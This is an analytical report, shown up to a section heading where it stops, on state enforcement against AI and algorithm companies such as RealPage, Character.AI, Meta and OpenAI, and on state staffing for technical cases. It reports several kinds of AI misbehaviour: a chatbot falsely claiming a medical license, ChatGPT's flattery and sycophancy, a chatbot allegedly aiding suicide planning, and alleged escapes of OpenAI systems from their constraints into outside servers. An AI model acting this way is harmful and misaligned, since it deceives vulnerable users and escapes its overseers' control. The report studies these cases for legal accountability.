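The Justice Department's Antitrust Division employs economists with doctorates, and it had recruited data scientists and technologists before it sued RealPage. A joint complaint does not show who did which part of the work, but few state antitrust units have comparable staff, so the states in the joint suit probably relied on the division for much of the economics and software analysis. Separately, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that pricing algorithms cost renters in the affected apartments an average of $70 a month.

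State and local enforcers sued early and kept litigating after the Justice Department settled. The District sued RealPage almost ten months before the department did, so a local office could at least plead the case without the department's analysis. The department settled with RealPage in November 2025 for no money. The settlement lets RealPage train its models on landlords' nonpublic data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and a court-appointed monitor checks its compliance. The ten states did not join the settlement. RealPage later argued that the settlement made their claims moot, and the states urged the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

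Nine of the states have settled with two landlords, each of which agreed to pay $7 million. Greystar, the largest landlord in the country, agreed to stop using any company's software that relies on competitors' sensitive data, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7 Million Settlement with Greystar* (2025). LivCor accepted a similar restriction in June 2026, in a deal that still needed court approval and would bring Massachusetts nearly $650,000, according to the state's *AG Campbell Secures $7 Million Multistate Settlement With Property Management Company Livcor* (2026). Kentucky settled separately with Greystar, according to Law360's *Greystar Settles Out Of Kentucky's RealPage Antitrust Case*.

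These sums are small next to the alleged harm. Greystar manages nearly 950,000 apartments, so its $7 million comes to about $7 per apartment, although many of them are outside the nine states. The District, suing on its own, obtained $9.3 million from two landlords (Brown, 2026, *D.C. Landlords to Pay $9.3 Million to Settle Rent-Price Collusion Case*). Private lawyers obtained settlements for renters of about $360 million, roughly 26 times what the nine states obtained from Greystar and LivCor together.

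A ban on using rivals' data is easier to define than a ban on charging too much, because nobody has to agree on the right rent. A lawyer can read a software contract, but checking compliance also means confirming which data trained a model and how old they were, which takes a technologist. That may be why the federal deal has a monitor. If the states continue against RealPage without the division's experts, they will probably have to hire their own.

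### Professional licensing: a chatbot with a false license number

Pennsylvania found a legal theory that needs almost no technical evidence. On May 1, 2026, its Department of State, which licenses professionals, sued Character Technologies on behalf of the State Board of Medicine, accusing the company of practicing medicine without a license. The company runs Character.AI, a service where users can create chatbot characters with their own personalities for other people to chat with.

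The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) rests mainly on one conversation. An investigator opened a free account with his government email address, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as a "Doctor of psychiatry". He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. It also told him that deciding whether medication could help was within its remit as a doctor, said it was licensed in Pennsylvania, and gave him an invalid license number. By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

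The state can prove these facts with a transcript and a search of its own license records. The Medical Practice Act does not require it to show that anyone was injured, so it avoids the dispute over causation that follows a death. It also alleges that a single false claim to a license is unlawful, so it does not have to estimate by sampling how often characters make such claims, as it would in a case about error rates.

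A second tester can also repeat the investigation. White (2026), a reporter for the news organization Spotlight PA, put similar questions to characters on other services in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave a false Pennsylvania license number. Where a service offered no suitable character, the reporter created a doctor by typing a description, so some of these results show only that the software will play a doctor when a user asks it to.

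Character Technologies says its characters are fictional and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). A user created Emilie, according to the law firm Dechert, so a court would have to decide whether a company practices medicine when a user's character claims to be a doctor. The state's best reply is probably that the user wrote a description, but the company's model appears to have produced the license number. The company could also argue that the chatbot's words are protected speech. None of these legal questions requires explaining how the model works, but the state could lose on any of them.

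Licensing law has a gap like the one in deception law. A company could train its chatbots to deny being doctors but still let them discuss the same symptoms and give the same bad advice. The state would then have to argue that the advice itself was the practice of medicine, which is much harder to prove from a transcript.

The state wants an injunction and no damages. It could check compliance by repeating its test, but Character.AI's users have created more than 18 million characters. If investigators tested 300 at random and none claimed a license, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of all characters, or about 180,000, do so. Investigators would do better to search for medical terms, as the first investigator did, though they could miss characters that start claiming credentials partway through a conversation.

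The state investigated without waiting for a patient to be injured. It set up a 12-member task force in February, along with a complaint form, a hotline and an email address, according to the Shapiro Administration. Its investigator acted much as one would when checking on an unlicensed dentist. Other licensing boards could use the same method on chatbots that pose as lawyers or therapists, but it would help little against a hiring score, because no law requires hiring software to hold a license.

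The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12. The filing does not automatically stop Pennsylvania's case, because federal bankruptcy law generally lets governments continue suits to enforce public safety laws. Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Among other conditions, they want any buyer to remove characters that present themselves as doctors, therapists or attorneys, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A bankruptcy sale could therefore give Pennsylvania the change it wants without a ruling on whether the company practiced medicine.

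### Do untried claims matter?

Pieces still insists that its error rate was accurate, Texas still calls its case a success, and nobody outside the two sides knows who was right. The main objection to building cases that end in settlement is that the technical claim never gets a proper test. A company may pay a modest sum because a lawsuit would cost more, even if its product works as advertised. An enforcement office may announce a victory in a case it could not have proved. Other companies learn little about what the law allows, and later enforcers have no precedent to cite.

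Courts have tested very little in these four cases:

| Case | Theory | Payment | What a court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces | Deception | None | Nothing about the error rates |
| Earnest | Discrimination | $2.5 million | Nothing about the disparity or the green-card rule |
| RealPage | Price coordination | $7 million each from two landlords to nine states; $9.3 million to D.C.; about $360 million to renters | The renters' main claims could proceed under the rule of reason; no finding that anyone broke the law |
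| Character.AI | Unlicensed practice | None sought | No reported ruling on the licensing claim |

The RealPage litigation has come closest to a test, but the renters' case settled before trial. On the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the administrator, Angeion Group, tells renters that the court "has not decided who is right or wrong". A federal court has since approved the settlements, though in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026), a legal expert says this is not necessarily the final word on algorithmic pricing. A judge can approve a settlement as fair or lawful without deciding whether the software raised rents.

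In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruling on a family's suit against Character Technologies wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech (Moen 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*). Her ruling helps Pennsylvania a little, but it was a preliminary decision by one trial judge in another state, and the family later settled.

Enforcers can reply that their job is to change what companies do, and that a settlement does so years before a verdict could. This is convincing only if the conduct changed and the office can check it. Earnest's settlement has a mixed record on changing conduct. The company had stopped using the college default rate almost eight years before the settlement and the green-card rule two years before, so the bans mostly prevent a return to old practices. The annual testing and record-keeping requirements go further, and the office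 can check compliance through reports and raw data.

Texas got less from its settlement. Pieces paid nothing, the agreement may end early, and its main duties concern how the company describes its product. Hospitals may now get better information, but the agreement does not make the summaries more accurate. If Texas had paid clinicians to check a few thousand summaries before it settled, it could have published a measured error rate. That would have been useful to every hospital considering the software, even if the company admitted nothing.

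Greystar and LivCor agreed to stop using a category of software, which changes what they do even if no court ever finds that they fixed rents. But banning a harmless tool would be a mistake, and after a settlement nobody has a reason to check whether the tool caused harm. The Yardi ruling shows that this risk is real, since software that looks similar from the outside may handle data differently.

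An office with less expertise may also get worse settlements. A company's lawyers can guess whether the office could afford an economist or prove a less discriminatory alternative at trial, and they will offer less if they think it could not. An office that never litigates such claims also gives its staff no practice in proving them. Massachusetts could get Earnest to settle largely because the state's other allegations rested on documents that the company could not easily dispute. Against a lender that had kept careful records, given accurate reasons for rejections and tested its model, but still rejected far more Black applicants, the office would have had only the statistical claim.

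## Chatbot cases: visible harm, complex system

A chatbot case usually starts with harm a family can see, sometimes a death, and there is often a transcript of what the chatbot wrote. This helps explain why states have moved faster against chatbot companies than against other AI developers. It is harder for the state to prove that the product's design caused the injury, and for a judge to decide what the company must change.

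### The Meta litigation

States developed this kind of case against social media companies. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta together in federal court in California, and nine attorneys general sued in their own states, according to Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The states alleged that Meta had deliberately designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children and hidden this from the public. They also accused it of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, which breaks the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The trial opened in Oakland in August 2026, and Meta settled in its second week.

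Ortutay puts the settlement at $17 billion, and the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction* (2026), published later that day, puts it at up to $18 billion. Sorace's *Meta settles federal trial over claims Facebook, Instagram addict children* (2026) reports up to $17.1 billion for the 29 states, so the rest may go to states that sued separately. Even $18 billion is only about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

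The states' investigation began with internal Meta files that Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. In one slide, Meta's researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, so even with a damaging document, enforcers needed someone who could check the survey behind it.

A second whistleblower, former engineering director Arturo Béjar, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that he had sent the company's leaders survey results about teenagers who received unwanted sexual advances. An insider like Béjar can give an office without engineers some of the knowledge it lacks, such as what safeguards the company could have built.

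Documents and insiders may be enough for a deception claim. To prove that the product harmed teenagers, a state also needs expert witnesses, and researchers disagree about the size of the effect. A National Academies of Sciences committee concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, but accepted that it can harm some of them.

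Meta settled before the jury had to choose between the experts. The settlement came the day after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began testifying and before Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, could take the stand. Nobody outside the negotiations knows which evidence counted most, but the timing may mean that Meta did not want a jury to hear Zuckerberg answer questions about its documents.

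The proposed settlement covers 52 attorneys general, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Meta must cap children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, stop push notifications during weekday school hours and limit features such as "like" counts. It must also check users' ages more reliably, filter harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm, and give parents better controls.

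An investigator with a phone and an account registered to a 14-year-old could check the time cap and the notifications in a few days. Age checks are harder to judge, because measuring how many children get past them takes either Meta's data or a large test. An office would have to sample what many accounts are shown to check the content filters. The settlement came almost five years after the investigation began, and nearly every state shared the cost.

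### Character.AI

States learned of the dangers of Character.AI from a private lawsuit. Several of them, including Illinois, began investigating after the family of the 14-year-old who died sued the company in 2024, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office. The family alleged that the chatbots had drawn the boy into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. An office only had to read the complaint or the press coverage to learn of the harm.

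The investigation identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. Kentucky and Pennsylvania sued on their own, but the larger group had apparently not filed a joint suit when the company entered bankruptcy in October 2026. Forty attorneys general then filed a notice describing chatbots that encouraged children to use illegal drugs, commit crimes and hide content from their parents, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026).

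The states worry that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's recent restrictions on minors' access to some chatbot features, which the company adopted voluntarily. They also worry that a buyer might want the company's records of private conversations about users' mental health and relationships. The states have reserved the right to challenge any sale or bankruptcy plan.

A generalist office is well equipped for this part of the case. Bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data that a company promised customers not to transfer, so the states can argue from a privacy policy without explaining how a chatbot works. The states are less likely to collect much money, because a claim for penalties usually competes with the company's other unsecured debts. An office that takes years to investigate a young AI company may win little except conditions on the sale.

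### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over the design and safety of ChatGPT, according to Quartz (2026). The state also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Four of the ten counts allege unfair or deceptive practices, and the others allege negligence, product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) illustrates how far an office can get with public material. The state claims direct knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief", as plaintiffs often do before seeing the other side's files. For evidence of harm, it draws on news reports, academic studies and chat transcripts that families had already filed in private suits. In one set of transcripts, ChatGPT allegedly helped 16-year-old Adam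 Raine plan his suicide. In another, it allegedly answered a student's questions about guns and crowds before he killed two people at Florida State University in 2025.

Florida also relied on other people to analyze the transcripts. The Washington Post had examined 47,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that the chatbot said yes about ten times as often as no. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had analyzed the conversations in which ChatGPT persuaded a man named Allan Brooks that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. Adler found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

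Other allegations concern decisions inside OpenAI. According to The Decoder, one is that Altman cut short safety testing of GPT-4o, and another is that the company gave safety work 1 to 2 percent of its computing power after promising 20 percent. Florida could check both against company records without an engineer.

Some of the studies would be easier to attack in court. Florida cites research in which chatbots 90% of the time supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month, but that figure pools ChatGPT with other chatbots. It also cites a four-week study in which the people who used ChatGPT most each day were lonelier and socialized less, but lonely people may use chatbots more. An expert witness for OpenAI would raise both points, and the state would need its own expert to answer them.

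Florida asked for damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and an order against further violations. It alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one willful violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. The state would first have to prove how many children under 13 use ChatGPT, and OpenAI probably has the best data on users' ages.

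Part of the case concerns data collected from those children, which COPPA regulates. A company can usually move a case that depends on federal law to federal court, so Florida disclaimed any federal claim and cited COPPA only to show what counts as unfair under state law. OpenAI tried to keep the case from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. By July the suit was before a federal judge, according to Breckenridge's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida's careful drafting succeeded, and in September the court sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

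### From one suit to nine

A coalition of attorneys general had already requested information from OpenAI on a wide range of topics, and the company said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). In August, Iowa led 15 states in a separate inquiry into a security incident that involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's opinion column for privacy professionals, groups the incident with several other recent cybersecurity incidents at leading AI companies. Few states require developers to report such incidents, so the attorneys general had to request the information themselves.

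On October 14, eight states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own courts. They were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. All eight allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe while it rushed safety testing and allowed harm to minors.

The states adapted the suits to their own statutes. Arkansas added a claim under its children's privacy law. Montana used its general privacy law, which requires consent before a company uses a design feature to significantly extend a minor's use of a service. Iowa emphasized older residents because harm to them can increase the penalties.

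According to Zweifel-Keegan, the suits draw on the same limited evidence, such as chat logs and whistleblower accounts. Some of it had been circulating for a while. In a letter about chatbots that the Iowa Attorney General published, attorneys general quoted a chatbot assuring a user that he was "not hallucinating this", and Florida quotes the same words from the Brooks conversations. The nine suits rest partly on the same few transcripts, though they may look like nine separate investigations. Such overlap is normal at the start of a case, and the states can now demand OpenAI's files.

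Zweifel-Keegan writes that the eight states filed separately because they want local juries to hear their cases. An Iowa jury may be more willing to punish a California company for harming local children than a federal judge would be to approve a complicated order. Separate trials also mean that a loss in one state need not end the other cases. But each office has to prove its own case, and the same few experts may have to testify in all eight trials, whereas the 29 states in the Meta litigation presented their evidence once.

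### Arizona's five claims

Arizona's suit has five groups of claims, which Zweifel-Keegan considers a good guide to the suits that rely only on consumer protection law. The table orders the groups by how much technical proof they are likely to need, from least to most.

| Arizona's allegation | Evidence that could prove it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and App Store ratings | The statements themselves, set against internal test results and staffing records |
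| It offers unlicensed, unverified and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice | Transcripts from test accounts, and professionals who can grade a sample of answers |
| It failed to secure its testing environments and hid the hacking incidents that followed | Emails and dates for the concealment; system logs and a security engineer for the failure |
| It hid design features that make users dependent, such as humanlike behavior and flattery | Internal design records, and tests of how the features affect users |
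| It designed a dangerous, addictive product without adequate age checks or testing | Test accounts for the age checks; medical experts and engineers for the rest |

A lawyer could prove much of the first claim the same way as in the Meta case. Pennsylvania has already shown how to prove part of the claim about professional advice, by recording a chatbot that claims to have a license. The allegation that the advice is often inaccurate takes more work to prove, because a few bad answers don't establish how often the chatbot is wrong. The state must also weigh the errors against the benefit to people who would otherwise have had no advice.

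Arizona pleads the hacking claim as deception, so the main issue is what OpenAI told consumers and when. Engineers would have to judge whether the company properly secured its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test a model so that it can't affect outside systems. The claim may be weakest on whether the omission was material, since someone who uses ChatGPT to write recipes might not have cared about a security failure in a laboratory.

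The claim about dependence is based on the chatbot's humanlike manner and its sycophancy, or tendency to agree with users and flatter them. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too sycophantic. This helps the states because it shows that the company could measure the trait and reduce it. The states would still have to show that OpenAI knew the trait kept people talking and chose to hide it, and the best evidence would be internal experiments that compared versions of the model.

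### What a transcript proves

The last claim is the hardest because it requires proof of causation. A transcript shows exactly what a chatbot wrote to one person, which is more evidence than a state usually has in a product case, but it does not show what that person would have done without the chatbot or how many others received similar replies.

Suppose a million American teenagers use a chatbot. About 10 in 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 19 die by suicide each year, so about 100 of the million would probably die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of them would have written to it about their distress. A state that collected 20 such transcripts would have evidence of terrible conversations, but it could not tell from the number alone whether the chatbot had increased or reduced suicides. It would need to compare users with similar teenagers who did not use the chatbot,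 or compare outcomes under different versions of the model.

A transcript can still support a single case. If a chatbot gave a boy a suicide method or discouraged him from telling his parents, a jury may reasonably conclude that it contributed to his death, whatever the statistics show. Product safety cases often work this way. The state needs the statistics mainly when it argues that the whole product does more harm than good, which is close to what Florida and Arizona allege.

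An office can also avoid having to prove that a chatbot caused harm by proving that the company falsely promised safety. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, posed as teenagers as young as 13, and ChatGPT gave them detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets and self-injury, usually after a brief warning. An investigator could repeat that test in a week. If OpenAI tells parents that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe by default, the results would be strong evidence against that claim even if nobody had been hurt.

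### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told the press in June that its products had protections for minors, including a tool that predicts users' ages and a more protective mode when the prediction is uncertain (WNYC, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). Florida considers these safeguards inadequate. After the October suits, the company added that ChatGPT is for people 13 and over and that users under 18 need a parent's permission (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users rely on ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

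Those figures are evidence against the claim that most teenagers are addicted, but they reveal little about a vulnerable minority. If 2% of teenage users spent four hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest averaged ten minutes, the overall average would be 14.6 minutes. A teenager can also use it for both homework and companionship. To learn about that minority, an office should ask OpenAI for the full distribution of usage by age, including the heaviest users. The request is simple, and OpenAI must already have the data to calculate the average.

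OpenAI also said that it wanted to work with states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". This is a fair objection, since rival chatbots probably have some of the same faults. But a consumer protection suit targets one company at a time, and others may follow. Levy notes that soon after Meta settled, it urged its competitors to adopt similar safety measures.

In private suits, OpenAI has raised defenses that states will probably face too. It argued that it could not have known what the Florida State University shooter was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow has told the court the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. The free-speech and foreseeability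 defenses are both weaker against a deception claim. The Constitution gives little protection to misleading advertising, and a state that sues over a false promise does not have to show that OpenAI could predict one user's crime.

### Could a court supervise the remedies?

In late September, Florida went much further than its original complaint, which had not asked the court to stop new models. The attorney general asked for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He considers the company unable to regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). He cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints and broken into outside servers and government websites, sometimes without the company's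 knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). The eight October suits seek penalties, deletion of data and injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI has certain safeguards in place.

No court appears to have ruled on any of these requests by early December 2026. The only reported ruling in the state suits against OpenAI returned Florida's case to state court. The Meta trial ended without a verdict. Judges have therefore not decided whether a chatbot's design can be an unfair practice, or whether consumer protection law allows a court to stop a company from developing a product.

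Some of the requests would be much easier for a court to enforce than others. Investigators could use test accounts to check a ban on minors, although they would miss children who borrow an adult's login. A court could order OpenAI to delete stored conversations and have an auditor confirm it, but that would not undo the conversations' influence on a model already trained on them. The company might have to retrain the model or discard it, as the FTC required of the photo app Everalbum in 2021.

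A halt to new models would be the hardest to supervise. According to Florida, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, and it often updates models between releases. A judge would have to decide when an update becomes a new model, what counts as a guardrail and who is independent enough to approve it. An investigator can detect from outside that a website ignores an opt-out signal, but could not detect a breach of the halt that way because training happens inside data centers.

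The remedy also fits the legal claims badly. If OpenAI misled consumers about safety, the obvious order would require it to correct the statements or fix the product they bought. The states' best answer is that a model that escapes during testing is dangerous before anyone can buy it, so only an order that covers development would prevent the harm. OpenAI could reply that the victims of such an escape are the owners of the hacked servers, whom computer crime law already protects. A court might accept the states' argument if they could show that residents' data were at risk, but they would need security engineers to show this.

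Courts have supervised complex software before. A 2002 federal antitrust decree against Microsoft created a committee of three technical experts with access to the company's source code, and it remained in force until 2011. A judge in an OpenAI case could appoint a similar group at the company's expense. But the Microsoft experts mainly checked whether the company shared technical information with competitors, a duty the decree spelled out in detail. Experts can't verify that a model has adequate safeguards without a definition of "adequate", which an attorney general seeking such an order will have to propose.

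## How offices hire, share and buy expertise

An attorney general needs expert advice on which safeguards are adequate before asking a judge to order them for an AI model. At a national symposium in 2023 or 2024, attorneys general discussing algorithms with a panel of academics admitted that even formulating questions was complicated, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs "Regulating Algorithms"*. Since then, offices have hired technologists, pooled work with other states and paid private law firms.

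### Budgets and staff

CalPrivacy is probably the best-funded state office that works only on privacy. In 2024-25 it had $12.3 million and about a dozen attorneys and technologists in its enforcement division, according to IAPP. Its 2026-27 budget is $19.7 million, about 50 cents per Californian, and includes nine new positions, according to Chitambira's (2026) *Administrative & Budget Update* to the agency's board in August. The agency had 53 positions the year before, according to Chitambira's February update. The newest figures for most other states are from 2024 or early 2025, and some of those offices have probably grown since.

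| Office | Date | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalPrivacy, whole agency | 2026-27 | $19.7 million | 53 positions plus nine new ones |
| Texas AG, enforcement of the privacy law | 2024 | More than $5 million | No figure; about $1 million is for salaries |
| Colorado AG, consumer protection and antitrust | 2024 | Under $6.7 million | About 45 |
| Maryland AG, consumer protection | 2024 | $12.5 million | No figure |
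| Several states whose privacy laws began in 2025 | Early 2025 | No figure | Two attorneys and a technologist for privacy |
| Utah and Virginia | Early 2025 | No figure | One attorney for privacy |

The budgets cover different work. Colorado's section also handles ordinary fraud and antitrust cases, so its 45 employees don't work only on privacy. CalPrivacy writes rules and runs a platform where residents can ask all registered data brokers to delete their information at once. Nearly two-thirds of its latest budget increase comes from a fund for regulating those brokers. In Texas, nearly $4 million of the earmarked money is for outside fees and services, apparently mostly a computer system.

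More states have started to hire technologists, including at least six (California, Texas, Oregon, Connecticut, Minnesota and Delaware) by June 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Law Enforcement Enhanced By States' Tech Hiring Push* (2025). Maryland's attorney general asked legislators to fund such staff with a tax on data brokers, warning that the state was "slipping behind" despite its strong privacy law.

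Most of this hiring is for enforcing privacy laws, so the new technologists may not have the skills to investigate a biased scoring tool. Someone who can trace which advertisers receive a website visitor's data may not know how to design a statistical test of a hiring model or judge a less discriminatory alternative. A state with one technologist will usually have to choose between these skills.

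Even an office with technologists can run short of lawyers. In early 2026 CalPrivacy asked for five more attorneys and an analyst for enforcement, according to California's Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). Each of its attorneys had about 58 cases under the state's main privacy law, and thousands more cases were waiting. The agency had received more than 6,000 complaints in 2025, and its enforcement attorneys were spending about a quarter of their time reading them. An agency seeking money has reason to stress its backlog, but its request for attorneys rather than technologists suggests that technical skill was not its most urgent shortage.

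The agency is also creating a team to audit businesses, which could uncover problems that no customer has noticed. In May the agency's executive director said the first audits would begin in 2026 (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2026). In August the agency still listed building the audit team among its future budget needs.

### What a technologist does in a case

CalPrivacy's case against Honda grew out of a review of companies that make internet-connected cars, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Honda Settles With CPPA Over Privacy Violations* (2025). The agency opened the investigation on July 31, 2023, and issued its decision in March 2025. Its *Order of Decision* (2025) gives enough detail to follow the investigation step by step. The agency has not published who did which task, but its head of enforcement, Michael Macko, told Bloomberg Government that a team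 of attorneys and technologists is the best way to reach that level of detail.

The investigators started with what a customer would see, a single web form that Honda used for five kinds of privacy request. Every request required eight pieces of information, including a full address and phone number. California law lets a company verify someone's identity before it deletes, corrects or discloses their data, because an impostor could do real damage. But a company may not require verification from someone who only wants it to stop selling their data, because an impostor could do little harm by asking for that.

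They then had to learn how Honda's systems worked. Honda generally needed only two pieces of information to find a customer in its database, so the form's other fields were unnecessary for an opt-out. An outsider could not have known this from counting the fields on the form. Honda supplied documents, answered questions and sent a representative to meet the agency. A technologist helps most at this stage because they know to ask how the company matches a request to a customer record.

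The website's cookie tool was easier to test. A visitor had to click a switch and then a confirmation button to turn off advertising cookies, but could turn them back on with one click. California requires the more private choice to be as easy as the less private one, and anyone can check this by counting clicks.

The agency also examined how Honda shared website visitors' information with advertising companies. The law requires contracts that limit what those companies may do with the information, and Honda could not produce them when the agency asked. A technologist can identify the recipients from a website's traffic, so the lawyers know which contracts to demand.

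Finally, the agency counted the people affected. In less than three months of 2023, Honda had required at least 119 people to give too much information, wrongly denied 20 requests, and made 14 people confirm personally that they had authorized someone to act for them. At $2,500 each, these 153 cases account for $382,500, or about 60%, of the $632,500 fine. Honda neither admitted nor denied most of the findings, according to ZwillGen's *In its First Settlement, CPPA Settles with Honda Over Alleged Privacy Violations* (2025).

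A lawyer could have done much of this work, but the agency's next case, against the clothing retailer Todd Snyder, shows more clearly why an office might need a technologist. For 40 days in late 2023, visitors who tried to change their cookie settings saw a banner that disappeared immediately, so they could not opt out. The same configuration fault kept the site from processing browsers' opt-out signals, according to Privacy Daily's *Menswear Retailer Fine Shows Calif Privacy Agency Looking Beyond Surface Compliance* (2025).

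An investigator who saw the privacy banner vanish from Todd Snyder's website might have recorded only a broken button. Investigators need technical knowledge to recognize that the fault also affected people who never clicked the button, and they usually need a record of changes to the site to establish how long it lasted. Todd Snyder had relied on outside privacy software without checking that it worked. The California Privacy Protection Agency held the retailer responsible and fined it $345,178, according to Inside Privacy's *Clothing Retailer Todd Snyder, Inc. Settles CPPA Allegations*.

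Technologists can also help before an office sends its first demand and after a company agrees to settle. Kirsten Hilton of the Oregon Department of Justice told Bloomberg Government that technologists can check whether a company could technically do what the office asks. A demand for a model's inputs, outputs and test results is harder to evade than one for "the algorithm", which may produce thousands of useless files. Michele Lucan, who heads the privacy section in Connecticut's AG office, expected technologists to help write settlement terms but said in June 2025 that the office was still "getting there on a few cases".

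Neither California case required anyone to judge whether a model was accurate or fair, so they are weak evidence of how well the agency would handle a biased scoring tool.

### Sharing staff and cases between states

In April 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) and the attorneys general of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, New Jersey and Oregon founded the Consortium of Privacy Regulators (CalPrivacy, *State Regulators Form Bipartisan Consortium to Collaborate on Privacy Issues*, 2025). Minnesota and New Hampshire joined that October (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota, New Hampshire Join Privacy Enforcement Coalition*, 2025). Maryland has also joined, and Vermont became the twelfth member in August 2026 (CalPrivacy, *State Collaboration Continues Growing as Vermont Joins Consortium of Privacy Regulators*, 2026). The members come from 11 states, about half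 of the states with comprehensive privacy laws. Texas, which has one of the larger privacy budgets, is not a member.

Members of the Consortium of Privacy Regulators signed a memorandum of understanding, agreeing to meet regularly, share enforcement priorities, coordinate investigations and use one another's technical and legal expertise, according to Skadden's *Eight-State Consortium of Privacy Regulators Marks Shift Toward Coordinated Enforcement* (2025). The members' laws all let residents see and delete their data and stop its sale, so evidence that a website ignores opt-outs can be useful in several states. Evidence of a biased scoring tool would probably be harder to share, because states differ more in whether and where they forbid disparate impact.

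Members cooperated on the 2025 sweep of opt-out signals and on the Polaris case. CalPrivacy has also advised Connecticut legislators on a bill modeled on California's data-broker law, and its executive director has invited other states to contact the staff who built the deletion platform. That advice helps a state write a law or build a system, but not investigate a company. The members have not published how often one state's technologist works on another's case.

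In a multistate action, one state or a small group usually leads. The lead offices draft the civil investigative demands, read most of the documents, hire any experts and negotiate with the company. Other states may take on specific tasks or only comment on drafts. Each AG then decides whether to join the settlement, because each state's claims rest on its own law. States also need confidentiality agreements before they can exchange a company's files.

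Leading a multistate case can bring a state a larger share of the settlement. In 2022 Oregon and Nebraska led 40 states to a $392 million settlement with Google over location tracking, as ProPublica reported in a 2025 investigation with The Texas Tribune. An equal split would have given each state $9.8 million. Nebraska received $11.9 million, although it has less than 1% of the coalition's population. It probably received the extra money for its work on the case.

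Rewards of this kind reduce the free-rider problem, in which people can enjoy a shared benefit and leave others to pay for it. Suppose an investigation needs $200,000 of technologists' time and would be worth $50,000 to each of 12 states, or $600,000 in total. A state that paid the whole cost would lose $150,000, and if every state waits for another to pay, nobody investigates. If they split the cost evenly, each pays about $16,700 and comes out about $33,300 ahead. A state could still do better by letting the other 11 pay and collecting its full $50,000.

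IAPP reports that states with only one privacy attorney each, such as Utah and Virginia, still take part in multistate investigations. This is consistent with free-riding on other states' work but does not prove it. Even a state that does little work adds the penalties available under its own law, and a company has more reason to settle if one agreement resolves more claims.

If a state can rely on other states' experts, its legislature may see little reason to pay for a technologist when California has several. The state then depends on California to choose cases that matter to the state's own residents. The Consortium's members have announced that they share resources, but they have not announced a common budget that would require each state to contribute.

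### Private lawyers paid from the recovery

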